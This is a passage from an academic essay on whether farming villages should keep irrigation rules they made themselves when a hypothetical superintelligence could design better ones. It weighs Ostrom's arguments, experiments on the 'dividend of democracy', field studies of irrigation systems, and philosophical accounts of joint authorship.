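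Neither of the Ostroms argues in these texts that making rules is good regardless of the results. Elinor Ostrom's case is instrumental. Vincent Ostrom comes close to giving self-governance constitutive value, because he thought that people who make no rules are not governing, and that a society whose people do not govern is not a democracy, however well somebody else runs it. His argument would also need to show that democratic life is good for its own sake. He may well have believed this, but *Citizen-Sovereigns* dwells much more on the wars, coups and famines that followed when people trusted a single supreme authority. He therefore offers little support to readers who think self-made rules are good in themselves.

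Even Tarko's defence might support deferring in the hard case. If people's preferences about their society count, one of those preferences may be to live under rules they made themselves. The hard case's comparison of the two water rules leaves this preference out, but it could be added. Keeping the rotation leaves the average household with 20 fewer sacks a year. If the household would give up 25 to go on making its own rules, the rotation satisfies its preferences better. If it would give up only 10, the designed rule does. On this view, self-governance is worth exactly as much as the villagers think it is, so a village that didn't care about it would have no reason to object to losing it.

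### What becomes of the argument from complexity

The Ostroms' claim that nobody can survey all the options is the one that a superintelligence weakens most. It might remain literally true, since the number of possible combinations of 127 kinds of rule is 39 digits long, and perhaps no computer will ever go through them one at a time. But a chess program beats every human player without examining every possible game. To improve on the rotation, a superintelligence only has to find a better rule than the villagers did, not the best one possible. Lewis and Petersen note that villagers, on Elinor Ostrom's account, work by trial and error until they reach something good enough.

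Lewis and Aligica (2024), in *The Ostroms on self-governance*, trace a related argument about variety to Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist whom Vincent Ostrom got to know in California in the 1950s. Under Ashby's "law of requisite variety", whatever regulates a system needs as many different responses as there are conditions to deal with. A thermostat that can only turn the heating on is no use in a heatwave. The Ostroms inferred that a central agency with one set of rules could not manage thousands of different forests and canals, but that many local rule-makers might. This is a strong objection to a ministry with a model set of bylaws, but a superintelligence could write a separate rule for every canal and revise it every week, so it could have more variety than the villages do.

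In 1973, Vincent Ostrom also warned against taking the view of an "omniscient observer". He wrote that people who think they can see the whole picture and know what is good for others are more likely to go wrong. He was describing overconfidence, which a superintelligence might or might not have. If it knew the limits of its knowledge better than the villagers know theirs, the warning would apply more to the villagers.

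A superintelligence would also be right if it told farmers that it understood their canal better than they did. Farmers can often prove a planning ministry wrong when it makes the same claim. Hearing it from a superintelligence might still discourage people from thinking for themselves, but Ostrom could no longer answer the claim by pointing to the 127 kinds of rule they had invented.

### Knowledge that exists only in practice

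The best-known argument for leaving decisions to local people is that they know things no one has written down, such as which field dries out first and which gate sticks. Much of this argument would fail against a superintelligence with enough sensors, which could measure the moisture in every field each hour and ask villagers about the rest.

Asking farmers may not produce full or honest answers, though. Elinor Ostrom told Aligica that farmers' rules can be almost invisible to outsiders, because the farmers take them for granted and don't think them worth mentioning. Farmers may also have reasons not to answer honestly. One who knows that the superintelligence gives extra water to sandy fields will be tempted to say that his field is sandier than it is. In the village meeting he would have to say so in front of a neighbour who has ploughed the field and knows its soil. A superintelligence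 could check the soil itself, but other things that matter to a water rule are harder to check, such as how badly a farmer would take it if his brother-in-law got the better turn.

Nobody can know in advance exactly how people will respond to a rule they have never lived under. The villagers can't know this about their own proposals, and a superintelligence could at best predict it. Ostrom's view of policies as experiments therefore applies to a rule designed by a superintelligence too. Such a rule should start on a small scale where possible, with somebody watching for trouble and a way to reverse the rule. This is a reason for the superintelligence to be modest, but not a reason to let the villagers decide, because an experiment can be informative whoever designed it.

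In a hard case, the superintelligence already has all the knowledge it needs, so the argument from local knowledge cannot justify deferring to the community. The argument might still make us doubt how often anyone could be certain they had found a hard case.

### Preferences that form in discussion

A rule can only be better by the community's own standard if the community has one. Suppose the designed schedule requires half the households to water their fields at night. Before the meeting, hardly anyone has a view on this. Then one farmer says he would enjoy the cool, another asks who would mind her children, and an old man describes falling into the canal in the dark. By the end of the evening, the village has some idea of how much grain a good night's sleep is worth. A survey taken before the meeting could not have found this out, because the village had not yet formed a view.

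Elinor Ostrom came close to this thought in an article with several colleagues, which says that the skills needed for designing rules include choosing ends as well as means. Lewis and Petersen, who quote the passage, add that such a statement is unusual in her work. Her experiments offer a little support. When players in commons games could talk to each other repeatedly, they first discussed their problem and asked which joint strategy would earn the most for the group, then appealed to solidarity to encourage one another to pursue it. But more money was always better in those games, so players had to decide whose earnings to care about, which is simpler than deciding what to care about.

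A superintelligence might not be able to replace the villagers' meeting with a prediction of what they would conclude. If the outcome depends on who speaks first or who is ill that evening, there may be no single conclusion to predict. The superintelligence would then have to choose one of the possible standards for the villagers rather than apply theirs.

This seems to be a good reason to let the villagers hold their meeting, but a weaker reason to let them write the rule. The political philosopher Tom Christiano, whom Tarko quotes, suggests that citizens should set a society's basic aims and leave institutions to work out the means. A superintelligence could wait for the villagers to settle on their aims and then design a rule to serve them. But people often discover their aims by arguing about means, as the farmers did with the night watering, so the villagers would need to meet again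 to discuss the proposed rule, perhaps several times. Even when they had finally made up their minds, the hard case could still arise.

### Protection against a shared mistake

A superintelligence that makes the rules for every village may make the same mistake everywhere, whereas villages that make their own rules will each make their own mistakes. Elinor Ostrom wanted some redundancy in the design of rules, mainly so that communities could discover what works. Redundancy also means that when one village's harvest fails, another has grain to lend and a working rule to copy.

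Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 villages each have their own rules, which have a 5 percent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the other villages' rules. On average, 50 villages fail each year, and the chance that all of them fail together is practically zero. If the superintelligence's rules have only a 1 percent chance of failing but fail everywhere at once, the average falls to 10 villages a year. But all of those failures come in the one year in a hundred, on average, when all 1,000 villages go hungry with nobody to help them. If a failure does more than five times as much damage to a village when every other village has failed too, the villages are better off with their own rules.

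The superintelligence could give different villages different rules. That would guard against a flaw in any one rule, but not against a false belief it had relied on in designing them all. Only rule-makers who think differently from it can protect against that. Villages wouldn't be perfectly independent either, because they copy each other's rules, which the Ostroms counted as an advantage. Nor does the benefit require every village to govern itself. A few hundred could serve as a reserve for the rest, but it would be strange to deny self-government to a village that wanted it because the reserve didn't need it.

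A superintelligence could try to allow for this risk in its calculations, but if its judgement had a flaw it couldn't see, its estimate of the risk might have the same flaw. Lewis and Aligica recount Ashby's thought experiment about an automatic pilot. Normally, the autopilot detects when a plane drifts and steers it back. If someone has wired it backwards, it responds to drift by steering the plane further off course, and it can't fix itself because every correction goes through the faulty wiring. Something outside it has to change the connection. Lewis and Aligica argue that the Ostroms' levels of rules provide this outside correction in a community. When a water rule makes things worse, the farmers can change it at a meeting.

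A village's power to throw out a designed rule could also serve as a check on a superintelligence. The check would be imperfect, because the villagers might throw out a good rule or fail to notice a bad one. A second AI might do the checking better, but then somebody would have to check that AI, and Ashby saw that the problem repeats at each level. The argument is strong for any superintelligence that might be wrong. It supports the villagers' power to change their rules much more than it supports the particular rotation they have now. In the hard case, where we stipulate that the superintelligence is right, the argument gives it no reason to defer to the villagers.

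### Motives that outside control weakens

The Swiss survey suggests that a superintelligence should be careful about how it intervenes. On Frey and Jegen's account, the effect of an intervention depends largely on whether people feel it controls or supports them. The same water schedule might weaken the villagers' sense of responsibility for the canal if the superintelligence imposed it, but strengthen it if the superintelligence gave them the schedule to use as they liked. It also doesn't need to repeat the message about selfishness, and could treat the villagers as people who will do their share.

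DeCaro (2011), in *Considering a Broader View of Power, Participation, and Social Justice*, argues that people who take part in running an institution want to determine their own affairs and live in a fair world, as well as to gain income and information. If he is right, villagers would lose something under an imposed schedule even if it never affected the harvest, because it would frustrate those wants. But a competent superintelligence would count that frustration, along with the harvest, when it designed the schedule.

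Elinor Ostrom argued, on practical grounds, that lost motives are expensive to replace. For example, a state can collect taxes cheaply when most people think they ought to pay. This argument is weaker if the superintelligence can watch every gate on the canal at almost no cost. Nobody would take water out of turn, and the harvest would be as good as if everyone were honest. The villagers might still feel that they had lost something when they no longer needed to trust one another, but Ostrom's argument about cost could not explain that loss.

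## Whether rules work better when the people bound by them chose them

If outside control weakens people's motives, villagers might obey an imposed water schedule less readily than one they had voted for. Researchers can test this by letting some people choose a rule and giving others the same rule without asking them. In *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?*, Markussen and Tyran (2023) use "dividend of democracy" to mean the extra cooperation a rule produces when the people bound by it adopted it by vote. Tocqueville expected such a dividend because he thought a law had much more authority when the whole people had helped to make it. A large enough dividend could make the villagers' own water rotation worth keeping even if an AI could design a better one.

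### How large a dividend the rotation needs

The invented village's average harvest starts at 40 sacks, and full compliance adds 40 under the rotation or 60 under the designed schedule:

harvest = 40 + compliance × gain

If 60 percent of households obeyed the designed schedule, the average harvest would be 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 76 sacks. The rotation would match that if 90 percent obeyed it, since 40 + 0.9 × 40 = 76. It needs one and a half times as much compliance because each household that obeys adds only two-thirds as much to the harvest.

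If compliance with the rotation is only 1.4 times as high as compliance with the schedule, 84 percent of households obey the rotation and it yields 73.6 sacks. The village would then do better under the schedule, even with two households in five ignoring it. If more than two-thirds of households obey the schedule, the rotation cannot match its yield, because the rotation produces at most 80 sacks.

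So the dividend from choosing a rule can make up for a worse rule only where many people would disobey the better one. Gallier (2017), in *Democracy and Compliance in Public Goods Games*, makes a similar point about laboratory experiments. When the penalty for breaking a rule is severe, nearly everyone complies however the rule was chosen, so voting adds little. It would add even less if a superintelligence controlled the canal gates.

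### Voting on a fine

Comparing villages that made their own rules with villages that didn't cannot show whether choosing the rules mattered, because villages that manage to agree on a rule may be full of people who would have cooperated anyway. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, avoided this problem by running an experiment in a computer laboratory at Brown University.

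In the experiment, 276 undergraduates played in anonymous groups of four. In each of ten rounds, the computer paired every student with another group member, and both chose to cooperate or defect. The table shows what a player earned, in points worth two cents each. The bottom row applied only if the group later became subject to a fine.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 50 | 10 |
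| Player defects, no fine | 60 | 40 |
| Player defects, with fine | 48 | 40 |

The top two rows show a prisoner's dilemma. A player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, but two defectors earn 40 points each, while two cooperators earn 50 each. With these payoffs, cooperation fell from 32 percent in the first round to 7 percent in the tenth.

The groups then voted on the fine, which takes 12 points from anyone who defects on a cooperating partner. With the fine in force, it pays to cooperate with someone who cooperates, but only by 2 points, while cooperating with a defector still costs 30. A player who cares only about points should therefore cooperate only if he is at least 94 percent sure that his partner will. Like a water rotation, the fine works if people expect it to work. (The students never saw the word "fine". The instructions numbered the two actions and described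 a change in the payoffs.)

After the vote, the computer randomly determined whether it would count. If it counted, the majority's choice took effect, and the computer broke any tie. If it didn't, the computer picked one of the two sets of payoffs at random. The students learned whether their votes had counted and which payoffs they faced, but not how the others had voted. The researchers could see every vote, even those that didn't count, so they could compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same payoffs, but differed in whether their group had chosen those payoffs.

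About 53 percent of the students voted for the fine. In the next round, 72 percent of players cooperated when their group had chosen the fine, against 50 percent when the computer had imposed it. Among players who had voted for the fine, 82 percent cooperated when their group had chosen it and 58 percent when the computer had imposed it. Among those who had voted against it, the rates were 41 and 42 percent, so losing a real vote made almost no difference to their cooperation at first.

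To isolate the effect of choosing the fine, Dal Bó and colleagues held the mix of yes-voters and no-voters constant. The fine raised cooperation by 50 percentage points when the group had chosen it and by 36 when it was imposed, so its effect was 40 percent larger when chosen. Yes-voters cooperated 20 to 32 points more under a chosen fine than under an imposed one throughout the remaining nine rounds. After a few rounds, no-voters also cooperated more under a chosen fine, partly because they kept meeting cooperative partners, but this difference had faded by the last few rounds.

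Groups that split two against two offer an especially clean comparison, because only the computer's random choices determined what happened to them. Over the ten rounds after the vote, players in these groups cooperated 52 percent of the time under a chosen fine and 44 percent under an imposed one. This is a weak spot in the evidence, because there were only eleven such groups and the difference could easily be chance.

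Among yes-voters, cooperation was about 1.4 times as high under the chosen fine as under the imposed one. The ratio is unlikely to be the same for farmers sharing water as for students playing for points. But even if it were, the rotation would still do worse than the designed schedule, based on the calculations above.

### What the vote changes

Markussen and Tyran describe three reasons why a chosen rule might go with more cooperation, which they call selection, signalling and motivation.

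Cooperative people are more likely to vote for a rule that promotes cooperation, so the groups that adopt it have more of them. This selection effect can be mistaken for a benefit of voting. In the Brown experiment, three-quarters of the players under a chosen fine had voted for it, compared with about half of those under an imposed one. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, correct for this by weighting yes-voters and no-voters by their shares of all the students. For the first round after the vote, the correction lowers the cooperation rate under the chosen fine from 72 percent to about 63, which is still 13 points above the rate under the imposed fine. The method confirmed the benefit of voting in the 2010 data. It also works when nobody knows how people under an imposed rule would have voted, as is usual outside a laboratory.

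Signalling means that people can infer from a vote what the voter is likely to do. Someone who learns that most of her group wanted a fine may conclude that most plan to cooperate and that she can safely do the same. Markussen and Tyran cite work by Jensen and Markussen in which the dividend was much stronger in groups of two or four than in groups of ten, apparently because one person's vote is more informative about a small group. That suggests the signal would be weak in a village of 100 households. Farmers who have dug ditches together for years also have better ways of telling who is reliable.

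Dal Bó and colleagues tested whether such information could explain their result. In sessions with another 148 students, they told players whether at least two or at most two members of the group had voted for the fine. When the computer imposed the fine, yes-voters who knew it had at least two supporters cooperated 62.5 percent of the time in the next round, well below the 82 percent under a chosen fine. The researchers estimated that information accounted for about a fifth of the dividend. They also reasoned that students who were good at drawing inferences should respond most to what a vote revealed. But yes-voters with high mathematics scores cooperated equally often under chosen and imposed fines, and the whole difference came from those with lower scores. The number of students in each category was small, but there was no sign that skill at inference produced the dividend.

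Defenders of self-governance would most like to find that chosen rules work better because they motivate people to obey. People may think a rule more legitimate because they had a say in it, or feel closer to the group that made it, and so obey it even when nobody is looking. The Brown experiment's evidence for this is mostly the effect that remained after the researchers accounted for selection and information. But that effect could also arise because choosing a fine together makes cooperation the obvious thing for members to expect of each other, without anyone feeling more loyal to the rule.

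In a further experiment by Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, students added up sets of five two-digit numbers, at first for a flat payment. Some groups then voted on whether to switch to payment for each correct answer, while a computer decided for the others. Each student's earnings depended only on her own answers. If having a say simply made people keener, those who had voted for the new payment scheme should have solved more sums, but they didn't. The researchers suggest that the dividend from voting may depend on strategic considerations, which arise when one person's best choice depends on what others will do.

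Sharing a canal is more like the case of the fine than that of the sums, because it is worth waiting for one's turn only if the neighbours wait for theirs. But if a vote works mainly by assuring each farmer that the others will wait, a superintelligence might give the same assurance in another way, for instance by publishing a daily record of which gates had been open.

### How dependable the dividend is

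In a 2023 version of their review, Markussen and Tyran listed about two dozen papers that had found a dividend in some form, eleven with mixed or statistically insignificant results, and five that had found no effect or a negative one, especially among outvoted minorities. They concluded that the dividend is not a "stylized fact", economists' term for a regularity solid enough to take for granted. The published version, *A Dividend of Democracy* (2025), keeps that conclusion.

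The effect of letting people choose their own rules seems to depend partly on what they are used to. In Switzerland, Tyran and Feld found that people cooperated more when they had chosen the rule, even though the fine was too mild to deter a selfish player. When Vollan and colleagues repeated the experiment in China, people cooperated more under rules that the experimenters had imposed. But Baldassarri and Grossman found that groups in Uganda cooperated more under monitors they had elected than under monitors picked at random, so the benefit is not limited to rich democracies. Markussen and Tyran think it may help if people have lived for a long time under a democracy that worked. On that view, choosing rules would be more likely to increase cooperation in a village with an old and respected meeting than in one where a single family had always run the meeting.

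Gallier's experiment is the most careful of those that found no overall benefit from choosing the rules. He put students at the University of Mannheim in groups of three and gave each student 20 tokens a round. Every token a player put into a common pot paid half a token to each member, so the group gained and the giver lost. After ten rounds, the groups voted on a rule that everyone should put in all 20 tokens or pay a fine of 4. A selfish player would still put in nothing, because keeping all 20 tokens earned 10 more than giving them, which was more than the fine. As at Brown, the computer sometimes overrode the vote. Sometimes it also showed players what the majority had wanted before imposing its own decision, so Gallier could separate the effect of choosing from the effect of learning what others thought.

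In the first round after the vote, players gave an average of 16.1 tokens if their group had adopted the rule and 7.9 if it had rejected it. Gallier attributed 7.1 tokens of this 8.2-token difference to the rule itself and 1.0 to having chosen it democratically, an amount he could not distinguish from zero.

The people who had voted against the rule behaved more strikingly. When their group adopted it over their objections, they gave 14.7 tokens. When the computer imposed it and told them that the majority had wanted it, they gave 2.0. Gallier concludes that people are more willing to follow a rule they dislike if the majority has really decided on it. But the figure of 2.0 comes from just four people. Thirteen other no-voters, who had the rule imposed on them and heard nothing about the vote, gave 9.8 tokens, and the gap between that and 14.7 could be luck. (Markussen and Tyran summarise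 the paper the other way round, as showing that democracy made outvoted members less cooperative. Gallier's own figures do not support that.)

The dividend appeared first among the winners of the vote at Brown, but only among the losers at Mannheim. This disagreement matters to a village because nearly every vote on a water rule leaves some farmers on the losing side, and a few gates left open upstream can dry out many fields.

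The benefit of choosing a rule may also not carry over to people who inherit it. In *Inherited Institutions*, Langenbach and Tausch (2019) had a first generation of participants either vote on a mild fine or have chance decide whether it applied, then passed the result on to a second generation. The second generation knew how the decision had been made but not how the first had behaved. The first generation cooperated more under a fine it had chosen, but knowing that the first had voted for the fine did not increase cooperation in the second. The second generation cooperated slightly less when the first had voted the fine down than when chance had ruled it out.

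Most farmers in an old village are like this second generation, since their grandparents worked out the rotation. A laboratory generation has no parents to explain why the rule is a good one, so the result may understate what a village can hand down. Still, it suggests that a community has to keep choosing a rule to get the benefits of a chosen one. The members of Raj Kulo, the farmer-run system in Nepal, may do this each May when they review their rules for the season.

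Kenju Kamei's *Democracy and resilient pro-social behavioral change* (2016) reports an experiment in which people who had successfully voted for a policy that promoted cooperation seemed to cooperate more even under a later policy they had not chosen. If that holds outside the laboratory, governing themselves in one part of life might make people more willing to accept rules they didn't choose in another. Villagers who ran their own school and football club, for example, might be readier to obey a schedule from the superintelligence.

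### The price of taking part

Voting in these experiments took a few seconds, but a village meeting takes an evening. In *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation*, Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues (2026) charged people for voting. They put 380 people into online groups of five for 25 rounds. In each round, everyone received 10 units of money and decided how many to put into a pot, which the experimenters doubled. Some groups always shared the pot equally. The others voted each round on whether to share it equally, give it to those who had contributed at least the average, or give it to those who had contributed no more than the average.

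Contributions averaged 3.9 units in groups without a vote and 7.0 in groups where voting was free. The average was 6.4 when a vote cost 1 unit and 5.1 when it cost 3. Abstentions rose from 2 percent when voting was free to 27 percent at the lower price and 40 percent at the higher one. Contributions fell because more people left the voting to others; those who still voted mostly did not start rewarding low contributors. At the higher price, abstainers received more from the pot than voters in the same group did after paying to vote, which gave them a reason to keep abstaining. Groups paying that price received hardly more from the pot than groups without a vote.

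In the experiment, the groups without a vote had a different sharing rule, and rewarding contributors may raise contributions whoever decides on it, so the results do not measure the dividend of democracy. They do show that a self-made rule can suffer from the same problem it was supposed to solve, because everyone benefits from a well-run meeting, including those who stay at home. Groups can spend less time on meetings by making decisions easier to reach. *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent* (Hoffer and Niederjohn, 2025) found that groups tended to prefer less demanding voting rules when reaching a decision was costly and a decision they disliked would do them little harm. A water rule can badly harm a farmer at the tail of the canal, so a village has less freedom to relax its voting rule.

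### Evidence from real canals

Field studies can seldom assign rules to villages at random, but they observe people who depend on the outcome. The economist Pranab Bardhan surveyed 48 irrigation communities in the south Indian state of Tamil Nadu. They averaged 53 households per water source and little more than a third of a hectare of irrigated land per household. According to Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson's *Unequal Irrigators*, compliance was highest where the average farmer believed that the community, rather than the government or the village elite, had made the rules jointly. Farmers who believed this also spoke more favorably of how the water was shared. The elite broke the rules less often when they had written them.

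This fits the idea of a dividend, but there are more ordinary explanations. Rich landowners are likely to write water rules that suit them, and then have little reason to break them. A farmer who sees his neighbours following the rules may also be more willing to describe them as everyone's rules, in which case compliance would produce the belief in joint authorship rather than the reverse. Bardhan's *Water Community* (2000) also reports more cooperation in small and socially uniform groups and where guards watched the water, and less where landholdings were unequal or farmers had close links to a town. Some of these conditions probably make it easier both to agree on a rule and to keep it.

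Survivorship bias may also distort comparisons between canals run by farmers and canals run by government agencies. Shui Yan Tang compiled case studies of 47 irrigation systems in 15 countries, 29 of them run by farmers and 14 by agencies. Among communities with social and cultural divisions, some farmer-run systems performed well, while all the agency-run ones performed poorly. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson point out that this difference may be an illusion, because farmers who quarrel too badly to run a canal will have abandoned it before any researcher arrives, while an agency can keep a bad canal going for years.

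Wai Fung Lam analysed 127 irrigation systems in Nepal, 104 run by farmers and the rest by the national Department of Irrigation. Some had modern headworks, the permanent structures that divert water from a river into a canal. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson report that, contrary to what an engineer would expect, the systems with modern headworks did worse on all of Lam's measures: the physical condition of the canals, the delivery of water and the productivity of the fields.

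Lam's explanation is that modern headworks strengthen the bargaining position of farmers near the head of the canal. A simple dam of stones and branches tends to wash away in a flood, and rebuilding it takes many hands. Farmers at the head then need the labour of those at the tail, who can ask for a fair share of the water in return. With a concrete dam, the farmers at the head can manage alone. The improvement therefore removed a reason for cooperating that the engineers probably never knew was there. (Nobody assigned the headworks at random, so agencies may also have tended to build them where things were already going badly.)

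Mazur finds something similar in an economic model he fitted to data from three Indian villages. Neighbours in poor villages often help one another through bad years, but each is tempted to drop out after a good harvest. If the villagers control the irrigation, they can deny water to people who drop out, so managing the water and sharing risks reinforce each other. If a central authority provides water that nobody can be shut out from, villagers can no longer make this threat, and they cooperate less.

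Both findings concern who controls the water and who depends on whom, which can matter more than who wrote the rule. They are a good argument against an agency that measures only the flow through the canal, but a weaker one against a superintelligence, which could also read Lam's work and might design a schedule that left farmers at the head of the canal with some reason to stay on good terms with those at the tail.

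### Choosing a rule and making one

The experimenters wrote the rules that the students at Brown and Mannheim voted on, and the students could only accept or reject them, without discussion. A village, by contrast, may spend years working out who should water at night. Making a rule could produce a larger dividend than choosing one, because the people who argued over it know the reasons for it. An experiment by Messer and colleagues, which Markussen and Tyran describe, hints at this, since voting raised contributions only when people could also talk to each other. But long arguments can leave grudges, and no experiment of this kind shows which effect would be larger. Bardhan's survey does cover rules that communities had made, but it has the weaknesses of a survey.

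In one respect, then, the laboratory evidence supports the case for AI-designed rules. A student voting on an experimenter's fine is in much the same position as a villager voting on a schedule written by a superintelligence. If voting made the students more cooperative, the superintelligence could get the same benefit by putting its schedule to a vote and winning. If this raised compliance with the schedule from 60 to 84 percent, the average household would harvest 90.4 sacks, more than the rotation could yield even if every farmer obeyed it.

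In the invented village, however, people have already voted against the superintelligence's rule. Imposing it now could go worse than imposing it without asking. Dal Bó and colleagues came close to testing this in their later sessions, when they told some players that at most two of the four in their group had voted for a fine that the computer then imposed. In the next round, 35 percent of these players cooperated, compared with 72 percent when players had chosen the fine. About half of that gap reflects the makeup of the group, since nearly three-quarters of these players had voted against the fine. But in the original sessions, only 15 percent had cooperated when the computer ruled the fine out. An unwelcome rule may therefore work better than no rule, though the village already has a rule that works.

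Voting down a rule can also do harm in itself. Gallier cites experiments in which people cooperated less after their group had rejected a rule than when they had never been offered one, perhaps because they took the result as a sign that their partners did not mean to contribute. The villagers are less likely to draw that conclusion, because a farmer who votes against the new schedule may simply be loyal to the old one. But if some farmers voted no because they hoped to keep taking extra water, their neighbours might guess why.

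### What people will give up to keep a decision

The dividend of democracy concerns what people do after they have chosen. A separate question is whether people want to choose even when it gets them nothing. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz study this in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), which Markussen and Tyran mention.

The wish to make a decision oneself is hard to measure, because people who hold on to a decision may just expect to decide better than anyone else would. Bartling, Fehr and Herz first asked participants on what terms they would hand a decision over to a partner. Later they asked the same people to put a price on two lotteries, one with the payoffs that would have followed from keeping the decision, the other with the payoffs from handing it over on exactly those terms. Neither lottery left anything to decide, so someone who cared only about the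 payoffs should have valued the two equally. If a participant valued the first at 20 francs and the second at 23, for example, she must have wanted an extra 3 francs for giving up the decision itself. Most participants wanted some such compensation.

This is the best evidence that people value deciding for themselves, apart from the results, and it gives some support to Tarko's defence of self-governance. If the average household would give up 25 sacks a year to keep making its own rules, it has the kind of preference that Bartling, Fehr and Herz detected, though it would be giving up much more than their participants did. Their study does not show that the participants were right to value deciding for themselves.

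It also measured how much people wanted to keep a decision that was theirs alone, but a villager has one vote in a hundred and often loses. If villagers value that vote only as a way to get what they want, they should be willing to sell it to the superintelligence for a few sacks of grain. Those who would refuse must value something else, perhaps deciding together with their neighbours.

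## Joint authorship and shared achievement as goods in themselves

Villagers who would refuse to sell their votes may believe that a community loses something when it stops making its own rules, even if the rules improve. Mike Gregory, a philosopher at Clemson University, tests that belief in *Democracy is Autonomy* (Blog of the APA, 2024). He imagines a state in which a benevolent algorithm makes morally perfect laws. It achieves everything people usually praise democracies for, and does so more efficiently, because nobody has to run elections or bargain over bills. The citizens are political equals, since none of them has any power over the laws. They also keep their freedom, because the algorithm interferes with them as little as it can. The algorithm resembles Mill's good despot, except that no person is in charge. Gregory thinks we would still feel that something was missing.

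If we valued making our own laws only for the results, or only because it stops some citizens from dominating others, we should be content with a perfect algorithm, and perhaps we should be. Some people may feel uneasy about one because they have never seen one and can't quite believe in it. Not everyone feels uneasy. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* cites a 2021 survey in which 51 percent of Europeans, and more than 75 percent of Chinese respondents, supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. But these people were comparing AI with their politicians, and someone who would happily replace a minister might still object to losing a meeting where she speaks and votes herself.

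In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, Lovett and Zuehl use a very similar example, in which a reliable deity supplies the algorithm. For readers who find this too fantastic, they point to the old complaint that a rigid constitution leaves people under the "dead hand of the past". The dead can't lord it over anyone, so the complaint must be about something else. This example is more familiar but harder to interpret, because people may be complaining that a constitution written centuries ago suits modern conditions badly.

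Gregory draws on Immanuel Kant for his own explanation of what is missing. Kant argued that a moral law can bind a person unconditionally only if her own will gives it. Gregory finds a parallel in Kant's political philosophy, in which citizens are free when they depend only on a public will they help to form, not on anyone's private will, and without this there would be no political obligation.

That seems too strong in the case of a canal. Suppose the superintelligence has imposed its schedule and a farmer opens his gate on his neighbour's day, ruining the thirsty crop she planted because she was counting on her turn. He has wronged her, regardless of who wrote the schedule. Gregory also holds that we can't judge democracy by how well it delivers results. If that were right, a village would have as much reason to keep a rotation that yielded 45 sacks as one that yielded 95.

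Other explanations treat the missing good as one among several. Lechterman describes the idea that policies made without us would leave us alienated, because we could no longer see the social world as something we made. Kapelner argues in a thesis that citizens who rule justly together act for one another's sake, and that this mutual service is valuable in itself. Lovett and Zuehl give the most detailed account of what would make a rule our own.

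### How a rule can be a joint work

Lovett and Zuehl start with individual autonomy, which the philosopher Joseph Raz described as being part author of one's own life. Most people would rather choose their own partner, career and home than have a lottery assign them, and not only because they expect to choose better. Lovett and Zuehl conclude that authoring one's life is good in itself.

A person is the author of some part of her life only if she brings it about through her own intentions, so liking how it turned out isn't enough. If a woman's parents happen to pick the husband she would have picked, she is lucky, but she hasn't chosen him.

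The next step is that people can hold intentions jointly. Two housemates may intend that they paint the house blue together, though neither has any wish to paint it alone. Adapting a theory by the philosopher Michael Bratman, Lovett and Zuehl say that the members of a group jointly intend to do something when three conditions hold:

- Each member aims at the group's doing it.
- Each member has a plan for contributing, and the plans are compatible.
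- Most members are disposed to carry out their plans just in case they think enough of the others will carry out theirs.

The village's rotation can meet these conditions. Each farmer wants the village to share the water in turns and plans to open her gate only on her own day. Most would keep to their turns as long as enough of their neighbours did, much like Elinor Ostrom's conditional cooperators.

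People who share a joint intention are joint authors of what it brings about in the normal way. Lovett and Zuehl think this is valuable in much the same way as authoring one's private life. In a jazz quartet, the clarinettist follows when the drummer changes tempo, and all four players are authors of the song. Spouses may start out with conventional ideas about marriage, but much of its value comes from how they make it their own. If joint authorship is good in these cases, they argue, it is also good for citizens to jointly author the rules they live under. Its value would then be constitutive, as part of an autonomous life, and would survive in the hard case.

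The argument is weakest where it moves from music and marriage to rules. A quartet has good reason to play even if better players are for hire, and nobody suffers much as a result. Surgeons would not be justified in insisting on operating together when a machine could do it more safely. Neighbours making a water rule are like a quartet in that they do it with and for each other, but they are like surgeons in how much depends on the result. The analogy makes it plausible that joint authorship of a rule is worth something, but it doesn't show that it is worth 20 sacks.

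People can willingly follow a rule without being its authors, because authorship also requires a choice between options they see as decent and different. American privates presumably shared their generals' wish to liberate France, but a private who tried to organise an invasion of somewhere else would have faced a court martial, so Lovett and Zuehl don't count the liberation as a case of soldiers ruling themselves. Villagers who came to like an imposed schedule would be in much the same position. A village that has studied the designed schedule and turned it down had more good options than one that has never heard of it, so offering the schedule may make the rotation more fully the village's own.

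Authors have to take part, and they need to know something about what they are choosing. A villager who misses the meeting is not an author of its decision, and one who votes against the schedule without reading it isn't much of one. Lovett and Zuehl allow that people can be authors of something bad, but they are open to the idea that a bad life, especially a morally bad one, is worse for being self-authored. A rotation that wastes some water could still be worth authoring, but one designed to starve out an unpopular family might be worse because the village made it themselves.

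### Having only a say

A farmer makes her own decisions in her private life, but in a meeting of 100 households she has one vote. It isn't obvious that having a say in a decision has the same kind of value as making it. One reason for doubt is that a single vote hardly ever changes the result, so voters don't cause what they vote for. Lovett and Zuehl reply that a cause can contribute without being decisive. When a brick breaks a window, each atom in the brick contributes, even though the window would still have broken with one atom fewer.

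Another version is that authorship requires control, which no single villager has. Lovett and Zuehl accept that nobody can be the sole author of a collective decision, but the clarinettist is a joint author of the quartet's performance without controlling it. They think how much people author something depends on how much their shared intention did to bring it about. The intention's effect doesn't shrink when more people share it.

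This seems to imply that a woman would lose nothing if the village voted on whom she should marry. Lovett and Zuehl answer that she would often be outvoted, and that even when she won, she could easily have lost. But the same is true of a vote on water. A better answer may be that two people can decide on their own marriage, but villagers can't each decide separately how to share a canal that runs past everyone's fields, so they can only make the water rule together or have no part in making it.

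Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, thinks that talk of collective self-rule hides the fact that a citizen of a democracy is subject mostly to the wills of other people. Democracy offers her symmetry, in that nobody has legal power over her that she doesn't also have over them. Even if a community were a single agent that governed itself, Estlund argues, it would not follow that any of its members governed herself.

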